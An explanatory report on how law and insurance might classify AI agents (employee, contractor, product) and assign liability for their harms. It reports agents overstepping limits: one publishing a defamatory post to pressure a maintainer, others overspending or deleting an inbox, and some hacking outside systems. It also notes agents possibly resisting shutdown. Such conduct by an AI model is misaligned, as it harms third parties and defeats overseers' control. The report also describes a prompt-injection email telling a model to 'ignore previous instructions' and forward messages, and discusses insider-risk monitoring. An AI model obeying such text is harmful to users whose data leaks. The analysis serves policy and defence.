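# Employee, contractor, privileged software or remote-access tool: how to regulate and insure AI agents

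## What an AI agent is and what its category decides

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out steps towards a goal, working through tools and accounts that someone has given it. Companies use AI agents to answer customers, write code, book travel and buy supplies. When an agent makes an expensive mistake, somebody has to bear the loss. Lawyers and insurers have long had rules for deciding who, but they developed them for people, such as clerks and hired consultants, and for ordinary things, such as ladders and accounting programs. An AI agent shares features with both, so a judge, regulator or insurer has to decide what kind of thing it is before applying the usual rules.

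Five categories could plausibly apply to an AI agent: employee, independent contractor, product, privileged software and remote-access tool. Privileged software, such as a backup program that can read every file, runs with or manages more access rights than an ordinary user has. A remote-access tool lets someone operate a computer from elsewhere, as when a help-desk technician fixes a laptop in another city.

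### How an AI agent works

There is no universally agreed definition of an AI agent, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from GAO, the US Congress's auditor. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) included a product only if it met four criteria. It had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts, change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. To make some of these criteria concrete, they required each product to have write access to a computer and to manage at least three tool calls (requests to other software to do something) on its own.

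An AI agent is usually built around a language model, which on its own can only take in text and produce text. The developer therefore connects it to ordinary software that reads the model's output and carries out any requests in it, such as opening a file or sending a payment. The software feeds the result back to the model as more text, and the model produces the next request. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this as a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the task is done or a person has to step in.

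Anthropic gives the example of an AI agent that processes receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, sorts the expense and submits it through the company's system. Suppose the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent has no record of the cap. Although nobody wrote these steps in advance, the agent asks the user whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, then uses the policy to continue.

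Besides the model, an AI agent needs a harness, tools, memory and credentials. "Harness" is Anthropic's word for the instructions and guardrails around the model, such as never submitting an expense without the user's approval. The tools are the email, database or payment software that the AI agent can operate. The memory holds the conversation so far and any notes and documents the software retrieves. The credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that let the AI agent log in. Attackers can steal them, as the cyber security agencies of five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The same AI agent poses different risks on a corporate laptop and on a personal phone because it can reach different things.

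A chatbot runs on the same kind of model as an AI agent but only produces text. In GAO's comparison, a customer service chatbot can tell a customer where an order is, while an AI agent can use other systems to process the return. This difference affects who is to blame for harm. A person usually has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before anyone suffers, so that person's judgement also bears on blame. Staufer and colleagues point out that an AI agent can cause harm directly.

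A scripted program also acts directly, and companies have let scripts pay invoices for decades. But a programmer wrote every branch of the script, such as "if stock falls below 100 boxes, order 500", so anyone who can read the code can work out beforehand what it will do. An AI agent's steps are not written out in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls the sequence of steps an "execution path" and identifies two properties of it. The model chooses each step only when it gets there, so two runs of the same agent on the same task may differ. The result of one step also becomes input to later ones, so a document the agent opens in step two can change the email it writes in step nine.

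Attackers can exploit that feeding-forward. The owner's instructions and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model does not always distinguish between them. Anthropic gives the example of an email in a user's inbox that tells the model to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A vulnerable model might comply. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Anthropic trains its models to recognise it and monitors live traffic for it, but says its safeguards do not guarantee protection.

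### The developer, the deployer, the user and the outsider

The developer builds the AI agent. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to work, chooses its tools and gives it credentials. The user gives it a task. An injured outsider, such as a supplier who receives a bogus order or a customer whose address leaks, has no control over these decisions.

In practice "the developer" is often two or more firms. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued run on one of three families of model (GPT, Claude or Gemini), so a company that sells a purchasing AI agent probably rents the model from another firm. The AI Agent Index website notes that this spreads responsibility across several firms and makes it harder to say who is accountable. The developer can also influence what the agent does after the sale. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*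 gives the example of a shopping AI agent whose developer has set it to favour retailers that share revenue, through instructions the user never sees. Most products in the index do not disclose by default that they are AI, so a supplier may think it is emailing a person in the purchasing department.

Calling software an "agent" does not make it a legal agent. The legal term is older and means a person or company that acts for another, the principal, with the principal's consent and under its control, as an auctioneer does for a seller.

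An AI agent cannot bear the loss. Li, an actuary writing for other actuaries, states in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and that their actions legally belong to their owners. The first claim is solid, since an AI agent has no money and a court cannot usefully order it to pay. The second is ambiguous, because "owner" could mean the firm that owns the software and licenses it out, or the firm that runs it.

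### The four questions

An AI agent's category helps determine who is liable, what an auditor checks, what licence the agent needs, and which insurance policy applies.

Most claims by outsiders fall under tort law, the rules that make one party compensate another for a civil wrong. These claims usually rest on fault, which American lawyers call negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the injured party must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the courts recognise. The defendant is typically liable only for injuries it could reasonably anticipate. Courts have also been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial losses, where no person or property is harmed. This is a problem for victims of AI agents because many of these systems handle money and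 data.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong even if the first party was not at fault. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their jobs, so if a driver on company business carelessly causes a crash, the victim can sue the company, however well it trained him. If he crashes on a private errand, the company ordinarily owes nothing. Strict liability doesn't require anyone to have been careless. A commercial seller is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took every care, though the victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

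Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, add a rarer strict liability rule for abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon ones that stay highly risky even when people take reasonable care. They think the employer's rule could plausibly extend to AI agents. As a rule of thumb for US law, they suggest that liability will tend to fall on developers and providers when an AI agent is not up to the job or pursues the wrong goal, and on the user when someone misuses it. A user who knew the system's limits and deployed it dangerously anyway may also be liable. This is a reasonable first guess, but "user" covers both the company that set the permissions and the employee who typed the task, and their positions can be very different. Separately, under contract law, a company bound by an order owes the price whether or not anyone was careless.

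An audit checks from records what an AI agent did, under whose authority, and whether its controls worked. The category determines which records the auditor looks for. For a purchasing clerk, the auditor checks who gave the clerk authority to sign and up to what sum. For a product, the auditor needs the design and test results, and for privileged software, the access rights and the log of their use. An AI agent's execution path is hard to audit from any of these records, because a harmless-looking step may depend on something the agent read much earlier. The records can also be poor. Li cites OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that in early 2026 deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Reconstructing exactly what it did and why was not straightforward.

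A licence here means any permission that a person, firm or product needs before operating. An electrician needs an occupational licence, the maker of a pacemaker needs product approval, and a technician needs a client's consent before logging in to its server. An AI agent that sells insurance might need something like a broker's licence if a regulator sees it as a worker, but no licence of its own if the regulator sees it as the broker's software.

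Insurance partly follows liability, because companies buy much of their cover in case they have to pay others. A general liability policy covers claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as slander, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Commercial general liability insurance*. A business needs other policies for most other losses. Vouch, an insurance seller, describes cyber cover as protection against attacks, breaches and digital extortion. Errors-and-omissions cover protects a service firm when its mistake costs a client money. Crime cover deals with theft and fraud by staff or strangers. The California Department of Insurance (2024) lists crime under property insurance and general liability under casualty, which makes sense because crime cover repays the company's own losses, while general liability cover pays what the company owes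 to others.

Each policy has a trigger, the event that must happen before the insurer pays, and small differences in the facts can move a loss from one policy to another. In one of Li's hypothetical cases, an AI agent leaks its login details while calling an outside service, which Li classifies as a cyber loss. In another, an AI agent misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant, which Li classifies as an errors and omissions loss. When two AI agents swap details of a client's business while coordinating a task, Li classifies the loss as both. Insurers drafted many of these policy forms before AI agents were on sale, and some are now adding AI exclusions, as the law firm Fenwick reports.

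### One AI agent, several categories

A court, a regulator and an insurer don't always have to put an AI agent in the same category. Even the narrower question of whether AI is a product or a service is unsettled, according to the law firm Beale & Co, and jurisdictions are taking different approaches.

Part of the trouble is that Western law starts with only two broad categories, things and persons, as *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) recounts. A draft report for the European Parliament proposed making robots "electronic persons", while Idaho and Utah have declared by statute that AI is not a legal person. The main objection to personhood, which the same paper credits to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, is "responsibility laundering", meaning that people could use the machine to avoid responsibility.

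Cofone (2018), in *Servers and Waiters*, rejects the choice between two analogies, arguing that common-law judges, who reason by analogy, can compare a machine with more than two things. He places each comparison on a continuum from tool to person according to how far the thing could itself respond to legal incentives (agency), how hard its behaviour is for others to foresee (unpredictability), and how far people treat it as a human being (social valence). He also considers whether it has a body, but concludes that this does not help to place it.

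| Comparison | Agency | Unpredictability | Social valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Child | High | High | Very high |
| Domesticated animal | Low | Low | High |
| Wild animal | Low | Very high | Low |
| Corporation | Very low | Low | Very low |
| Tool | Very low | Very low | Very low |

What an AI system is compared to affects what a victim has to prove. If a self-driving car fails and goes off a cliff, injuring the person inside, Cofone compares the car to a domesticated animal. In many US states, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. The manufacturer owns the driving software, so it is in the same position as the dog's owner and is strictly liable. If the car is compared to a child instead, the victim has to show that the manufacturer supervised it negligently. Cofone thinks that is the wrong test,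 because the law's aim is for programmers to take care in the design, before the car is on the road.

The same comparison can also lead to different answers in different areas of law. Cofone discusses an iPhone user, accused of killing a friend, who had reportedly asked Apple's assistant Siri how to hide the body. He again uses the comparison to a domesticated animal. That would make Apple strictly liable in tort for the advice, but almost certainly not criminally liable, since most jurisdictions do not prosecute owners for what their pets do. If Siri had tricked its user into buying something, the relevant characteristic would be social valence, because the problem would be the user's trust.

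The judge and scholar Richard Posner objected that reasoning by analogy draws attention to the cases and away from the policy reasons behind them. Cofone accepts that people can rely too heavily on an analogy, but he replies that lawmakers need not adopt all the rules it suggests. They can start with those rules and adjust them.

The method is harder to apply to an AI agent that buys supplies than to Siri. With the self-driving car, Cofone could treat the manufacturer as the equivalent of the dog's owner, because it both owned the software and could best control it. A purchasing agent has a developer that owns the software and a deployer that wrote its instructions and gave it the means to pay, and the analogy alone doesn't show which of them corresponds to the dog's owner. Cofone's characteristics also leave out access. A fairly predictable agent with payment rights can do more harm than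 an erratic one that can only read, which is a good reason to keep the two computer security categories on the list alongside those from employment and product law.

### An invented example

The following company and its three incidents are invented. A distributor with $60 million in annual revenue buys an AI agent that reads supplier email and contracts, places orders and makes payments. The distributor has told the agent to keep each order under $50,000. None of the incidents injures anyone or damages physical property.

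In incident A, the AI agent signs a $400,000 order that nobody asked for, eight times the limit. On a smaller scale, OpenAI's experimental AI agent Operator reportedly spent a person's money without authorisation, according to *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on liability for AI agents by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

In incident B, hidden text in a supplier's email causes an AI agent to pay $400,000 to a fraudster.

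In incident C, the AI agent sends 20,000 customer records to a supplier. It uses valid credentials throughout.

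## The agent as an employee

Treating an AI agent as an employee means applying to its deployer the rules that make a company liable for its staff, not giving the agent pay or benefits. The idea has a small literature, including two articles cited in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026): a 2020 article by Anat Lior on the analogy and a 2023 article by Mihailis Diamantis that offers a "labor model" of corporate liability for AI. Incident C shows the appeal. If a human clerk at the distributor had sent 20,000 customer records to a supplier, the customers would sue the distributor, and the case would hardly involve the question of a design defect.

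### The argument

Lawyers call the employer's rule *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". The argument for extending it goes like this:

1. The deployer directs the AI agent's work and profits from it.
2. An employer answers for wrongs its employees commit in the scope of their work, because it directs that work and profits from it.
3. Nothing in that reason depends on the worker being human.
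4. So the deployer should answer for wrongs the AI agent commits in the scope of its work.

The first premise fits the distributor fairly well. It chose the tools, supplied the means to pay, wrote the $50,000 limit and keeps what it would have paid a clerk. But the developer also shaped how the AI agent works, so "directs" is only partly true. The second premise is a settled rule, but lawyers disagree about the reason for it. Some stress the employer's control over the work. Others say that whoever profits from an activity should pay for its accidents, or that the employer has money and the employee doesn't. The arguments from profit and ability to pay apply to AI agents more easily than the argument from control. Most of the dispute is therefore about the third premise.

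The employer's rule changes what a victim has to prove. A customer who sues over incident C in negligence has to show that someone at the distributor was careless, perhaps by giving the AI agent the whole customer file. Under the employer's rule, she would have to show that sending the records would have been a legal wrong if a clerk had done it, and that writing to suppliers was part of the agent's job.

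There is some evidence of how people assign blame when no such rule exists. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 Americans read accounts of accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and divided the fault as jurors would among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the participants, 36% put some fault on the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked again. Blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts.

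The rule for employers would assign all of that share to the deployer. If a victim has lost $100,000 and the jurors put 1% of the fault on her, she recovers $99,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under contributory negligence, which a few US states still apply. The experiment is only suggestive, since the participants judged short stories online and the range is very wide. Nguyen and colleagues favour a different remedy, which would let a victim collect full damages from any one party that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. The victim would still have to prove carelessness.

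### Scope of employment, frolic and detour

The employer's rule covers only conduct within the scope of employment, which roughly means the job and whatever naturally goes with it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) quotes a 1958 formulation under which conduct is outside the scope if it differs in kind from what the employer authorised, happens far outside the authorised time or place, or has too little to do with serving the employer.

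Disobedience alone does not take an employee outside the scope of employment. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus although his employer had forbidden it, and the company still had to pay. Otherwise any employer could escape liability by ordering its staff never to be careless.

Courts classify an employee's departure from the job as a detour or a frolic. A detour is a minor deviation from which the employee will return to work, such as a delivery driver stopping for a sandwich. A frolic is a substantial departure, such as the same driver spending the afternoon at his brother's house. The employer is still liable for an accident on a detour but not for one on a frolic.

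The distinction assumes that the worker has a private life. In 2000 the law professor Margaret Jane Radin wrote that computers, outside science fiction, do not go off on frolics of their own. Kolt, who quotes her, points out that such remarks long predate today's AI agents. But she still seems right on this point, because an AI agent that wanders from its task has no personal errand to run, and "malfunctioning at work" describes its conduct better than "off duty". If so, the frolic exception would almost never apply, and a deployer would be liable for more of an agent's conduct than an ordinary employer is for an employee's.

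*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a substitute test, based on a 1978 Indian Supreme Court decision that a bank employee's fraud was outside the course of his employment. For an AI agent, the test would be whether the act was within its "configured scope". This has a practical advantage, because configurations leave records and job descriptions are often vague. But it is unclear what counts as the configuration. The distributor's instructions capped orders at $50,000, but its systems let a $400,000 order through. If the written instructions define the scope, any deployer can escape liability with a strict enough prompt. If the permissions define it, the deployer is liable for whatever it allowed the agent to do, which is closer to how the court treated the bus company.

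### The coding agent that attacked a maintainer

A case from February 2026 shows how the tests work. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An account run by an AI agent proposed a small performance improvement, and he closed the proposal. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the post defamatory and an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

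The person running the AI agent came forward anonymously some days later. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a social experiment to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he had neither ordered the post nor read it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, in an isolated environment with its own accounts. Shambaugh's follow-up post, copied on the Longterm Wiki, adds that the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not explain why he left the agent running for six days after the attack.

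Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, reports that the operator had let the AI agent find bugs, propose code changes, respond to activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, and blog. Under the 1958 test, the post looks like part of the job. Blogging about its coding work was an authorised kind of act, even if the operator did not have a personal attack in mind. The AI agent published the post in the ordinary course of its operation, and the post served its assignment of getting code accepted. It was at most a detour, like a salesman insulting a customer who refuses to buy. If the post was defamatory, then on the employee analogy the operator is liable for it.

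Yao is less sure. Yao's scheme sorts each step by how far it departs from the human's plan, and under it the AI agent was moving towards a frolic when it wrote the attack. A complete frolic would release the operator and make the developer strictly liable. For this post, Yao would look at how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs. The employee reading seems better here, since the post grew out of the task the operator had set. But the analogy fits the operator badly. He made no profit, which removes half of the first premise, and he stayed anonymous, so a rule that makes him pay is of little use to Shambaugh.

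A further difficulty affects every AI agent. An employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one, and many wrongs involve a state of mind, such as carelessness about whether a statement is true. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, quoted by Kolt, objects that the agency model "presumes an underlying responsibility on the part of the AI system itself".

Daniel Gervais and John Nay try to get around this with what they call the phantom agent, an AI system whose acts affect people's legal rights although the law does not recognise it as a subject. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, summarise the proposal. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let them do the same with AI systems after weighing five factors:

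- how far the system went beyond what a human had directed
- how persistently it pursued a goal past obstacles
- whether its design invited people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting was

The matplotlib agent scores high on the first two factors. The factors are not an established legal test, and it is not obvious how a judge should combine them. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, also quoted by Kolt, offer a simpler rule, that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. A court could then ask whether the post would have been wrongful if a human assistant had written it.

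### Apparent authority and the $400,000 order

Incident A is mostly a question of contract. The distributor doesn't want the goods, and the supplier wants to be paid. The usual starting point is whether the person who placed the order had actual authority, which covers what the principal asked for and whatever the legal agent could reasonably understand as necessary to do it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant whose principal said to spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. The assistant may choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable, but an assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 personally.

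The distributor's AI agent had no actual authority to place an order over its limit, but the supplier couldn't see the limit. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a firm has to honour a deal if the outsider reasonably believed the person making it could commit the firm, and if that belief came from something the firm itself had said or done. A company that makes someone head of purchasing cannot rely on a secret cap on his spending. The distributor did much the same thing by giving the AI agent a company email account and paying for its earlier orders.

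The remaining question is whether the supplier could reasonably believe that this particular order was authorized. The supplier would compare it with earlier orders. If the distributor usually bought $30,000 of goods at a time, the supplier should have called to check an order for $400,000. If the distributor's human buyers had regularly placed orders of that size before the AI agent took over, the supplier has a good case.

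The user in one real dispute had a stronger case than the distributor. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Unlike the supplier, the organisers do not seem to have had a history of paid orders, and letting software write one's messages is fairly weak evidence that it has authority to buy a sponsorship.

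Deployers can also argue that the software acted for itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, and lost. Lee and colleagues stress that this was a simple consumer misrepresentation case and does not bind American courts. Still, the distributor seems unlikely to do better with the same argument.

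Some statutes may make apparent authority unnecessary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats an order as the deployer's own if the AI agent is the deployer's instrument and acts within scope. It cites an American uniform law of 1999 and an Indian act of 2000 that validate contracts formed by "electronic agents". This would help if the supplier's order desk were also an AI agent, because no human at the supplier would have believed anything about the order, and a court applying apparent authority would have to ask what a reasonable supplier would have believed. But under the statutes, a court would still have to decide whether the $50,000 instruction or the $400,000 permission defines the agent's scope.

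The employee category helps much less with incident B. When a fraudster tricks a clerk into a payment, the company loses its own money and has no injured outsider to compensate, unless a real supplier is still waiting to be paid. The distributor's best hope is insurance, and crime policies have their own definition of "employee".

### Objections to treating software as staff

**Software cannot consent.** Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of judge-made law, a legal agent must agree to act for the principal. Kolt quotes the Restatement's list of who can be a principal or a legal agent: individuals, organisations, government bodies and other entities that can hold rights and obligations. A comment on the same section classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them and rules them out as principals or legal agents.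 If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument.

The 2006 Restatement of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so classing AI agents as employees would extend the common law. Kolt says his own article does not apply agency law directly to AI agents. One objection to the employee category is that software cannot consent to employment. The reply is that consent matters between worker and employer, while the validity of a delivery driver's contract makes no difference to a pedestrian hit by the van. Gervais and Nay also hold that the law can attribute an act to someone without first giving the actor a legal status. The choice of category still affects victims, because if an AI agent is an instrument, like a forklift, they usually have to prove carelessness or a defect.

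Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A person who did this when buying for someone else would breach the duty of loyalty, a duty that software does not owe. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper, argues that an AI agent cannot have undivided loyalty, because the model's trainer, its host, the developer and the user all impose rules on it. An AI agent that obeyed only its user would be worse, since it would also carry out illegal orders.

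Even if all of this is true, it doesn't affect the outsider's claim, because a worker owes the duty of loyalty to the employer. If a clerk takes kickbacks and also carelessly emails out the customer file, the company is still liable for the leak. Disloyal software harms the deployer, which may never learn about the $425 offer.

Software has no assets, and most delivery drivers have too few to cover the damage a van can do, which is one reason the law makes employers liable for their employees. The more serious problem is a deployer with no money. *How to Count AIs* proposes "A-corps", companies through which people would deploy capable AI agents, and suggests that the law might eventually require them. The owners would have limited liability, although existing doctrines can already reach owners when their companies cause harm, and the paper is open to making owners pay more. An A-corp with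 no money couldn't have compensated Shambaugh, but he would have known which company was behind the agent.

Fines and prison do not deter an AI agent. A developer could train one to care about its own money, but Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Employer liability does not depend on deterring the agent, because it also gives the employer a reason to prevent harm. A deployer facing a large bill can remove permissions, change the model or switch the agent off. It can also correct every copy at once, which staff training cannot do.

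### Who controls the AI agent?

The remaining objections are harder to answer because they challenge the idea that the deployer directs the work. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Christina Lee (2025) argues that developers influence what an AI agent does while it supposedly acts for its user, and that this influence is persistent, extensive and hidden, though incomplete. She calls these developers shadow principals and thinks current agency law cannot deal with them.

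Employment law has some experience of workers with two bosses. When one firm lends a worker to another, courts ask which firm controlled the work that caused the harm. That question is harder to answer for an AI agent, because the developer's influence is built in and the deployer may not know about it. In incident A, the distributor can't easily tell whether the AI agent ignored the limit because of the distributor's badly worded instruction or because of how the developer trained it.

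Some of the alternatives put the developer in the worker's place. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes a hypothetical literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch authors' manuscripts to publishers. The paper argues that the company is the only plausible legal agent there and is fully responsible for what its software does. A similar issue arose in *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants sued a company that sells AI screening tools to employers. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), the court found it plausible that the employers had delegated traditional hiring functions to Workday's tools, which recommended some candidates and rejected others.

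Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. That may well be the fairest result, but it would be hard for a customer whose address has leaked to work out who those parties are. The employer's rule gives her one identifiable defendant and leaves the distributor to recover from the developer. Nguyen and colleagues expect the two companies to settle their shares by contract, as they are well placed to do. For a small deployer, the developer's standard terms may already have settled them. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers often use their terms of service to cap liability and require arbitration. Lee herself wants to adapt agency law to shadow principals rather than abandon it.

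*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) raises a different problem. An employer's liability depends on the right to control the employee, and an employer whose AI agent screens job applicants on its own, in ways nobody could foresee, may not have enough control for the rule to apply. Oliver pointed out that if more autonomy means less liability, operators can avoid liability by failing to control their software. The best answer is that the rule depends on the right to control, whether or not the employer exercises it well. A driver is still an employee when he is alone on the road a hundred miles from the office. California's AB 316 addresses part of the problem by barring a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although the defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

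More broadly, Kolt thinks that pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal, which employers use to keep staff in line, may all fail on AI agents. Pay assumes self-interest. It also addresses bad motives, like those of a crooked executive, when an AI agent's more common problem is lacking the competence for an unfamiliar task. Supervision is difficult because AI agents work very fast and in large numbers, and because firms buy them to outperform the humans who would check them. Dismissal may be expensive if the business has come to depend on the AI agent, and some AI agents might resist being shut down.

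Kolt's points are good reasons to expect accidents, but they don't justify leaving the victims with the cost, especially when a firm knowingly uses something it cannot supervise. They do reduce what liability can achieve. If the distributor can do little to make its AI agent safer, the employer's rule mostly makes using one more expensive.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and think deployers and developers can do a great deal to avoid them through software engineering. An AI agent usually reaches other systems through an API, a fixed set of requests that the other system will accept, and it can't persuade the API to accept anything else. If the distributor's ordering system had rejected every order above $50,000, incident A would not have happened, whatever the model had produced. That is a stronger guarantee than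 any employer gets from a staff handbook. Desai and Riedl would also train models in the duties of loyalty that current training methods leave out.

They are right about incident A. In incident C, however, the AI agent used valid credentials, and the systems may have been built to accept every request it made. Interfaces also have security flaws. Nguyen and colleagues mention that in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations' systems. Engineering and employer liability are also compatible, since the distributor is more likely to give its engineers time to build a hard $50,000 cap if it knows that it will pay for the orders that get through.

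### Auditing an AI agent like a member of staff

Apart from vicarious liability, the Restatement makes a principal liable for its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising a legal agent. This suggests that an auditor could use something like a personnel file for an AI agent. The distributor's file would show why it chose the product, how it tested the agent before letting it make payments, who set the $50,000 limit, who reviewed the orders and what anyone did after the first unusual one. The matplotlib operator's file would have a six-day gap.

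Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made a similar proposal in October 2026. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) says companies should think of AI models as an "insider risk". Companies use this term for harm by people who already have legitimate access, whether dishonest, careless or the victims of a stolen password. His reason is that engineers could trace the behaviour of older software to a particular piece of code but cannot do this with a model. He says a model need not be malicious to pose this risk, since any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He would start with the measures companies already use for powerful employees: establishing their identity, limiting their privileges, logging their activity and containing the damage they can do.

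Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, counts seven rules in the proposal. The Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* lists tamper-proof logs, independent audits and disclosure of security failures among the measures. In Sydney the following month, Nadella said that every AI agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, just as an employee does. Neely (2026) writes in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that banks keep a register of who may sign for what, and that an analyst doesn't get signing rights over the treasury account just for being brilliant. Neely says most companies have no such register for AI.

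This kind of monitoring suits incident C particularly well. The credentials were valid, so a login check would have found nothing wrong, but someone watching for unusual behaviour might have noticed 20,000 customer records going to an address that normally receives purchase orders. Monitoring could also have caught incident B, in which the AI agent was in effect a compromised insider, if the payee was new.

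Kolt's concerns about supervision apply here too. Monitoring detects problems but doesn't prevent them, and using more AI to monitor introduces the same weaknesses. An AI agent can keep far more detailed records than a clerk, including its intermediate reasoning, although that text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Nadella writes that a model provider's assurances do not relieve companies of responsibility. This is a sensible warning, but it also serves the interests of his company, Microsoft, which sells AI systems and security software.

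### Does an AI agent need a licence?

A purchasing clerk doesn't need an occupational licence, so on the employee view the distributor's AI agent doesn't need one either. But only licensed people may practise law, and AI agents can do a good deal of what junior lawyers do.

A law licence shows that its holder has met a standard of competence, and the authorities can revoke it. A model could sit the exam, but the result would apply only to that model, which a deployer can replace overnight, as the matplotlib operator did repeatedly. Revoking a model's licence would achieve even less. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists the inability to forfeit a licence among the reasons software cannot be a legal agent.

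This leaves the licensed supervisor. American bar rules already make lawyers responsible for supervising non-lawyer assistants, and an AI agent doing legal research fits easily into the paralegal's place. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and defended them after others had questioned them. As Yao recounts, the court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. It fined them $5,000. The court did not need to decide ChatGPT's legal status, because the licensed lawyers had a duty to check the citations.

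The arrangement depends on the supervisor checking the work. A lawyer can read everything one paralegal writes in a day, but not everything a hundred AI agents write, and signing work without reading it does not protect anyone. A regulator that treats AI agents like employees would therefore have to limit how much AI work one licence holder may sign for, or require evidence that it was checked. If an AI agent advises clients with no lawyer involved, the regulator has no supervisor to discipline. It would have to pursue the deployer for practising without a licence or create a form of permission for the software itself.

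## The agent as an independent contractor

An independent contractor, such as a roofer, agrees to produce a result for a customer and decides how to produce it. The customer faces less legal liability than an employer would. If a roofer's ladder falls on a passer-by, she can ordinarily sue the roofer but not the homeowner. A deployer would therefore much prefer its AI agent to count as a contractor than as an employee.

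### The control test

Courts tell contractors from employees mainly by asking who decides how to do the work. In Yao's summary, a hirer who controls the means and methods is an employer, while a hirer who specifies only the result has engaged a contractor. The label in the contract doesn't decide the question. Gabison and Xian (2025) write in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that courts look at both the contract and the control the hirer exercised. Courts also consider who supplies the tools, whether the worker runs a separate business, and whether the hirer pays by the hour or by the job.

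The usual justification for not holding the hirer liable is that a contractor runs its own business. A roofer can charge for the risk, insure against it and train its crew, while the homeowner knows little about roofing and can't usefully supervise the work.

Yao thinks an AI agent working towards a broad goal resembles a contractor. Someone who types "arrange a speaking slot" doesn't choose whom the AI agent contacts or what terms it offers. This fairly describes how people use these products, but here too, having the right to control the work matters more than exercising it. The distributor supplies the tools and can rewrite the AI agent's instructions halfway through a job, read every message before it goes out, and withdraw the credentials. A roofing firm wouldn't accept those terms, and a court that found them in a human worker's contract would probably classify the worker as an employee.

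The distributor has no such power over the company that built the AI agent, and can't tell it how to train the model or which safeguards to add. Under the control test, then, the software looks like an employee and the company behind it like a contractor.

### When the hirer is liable anyway

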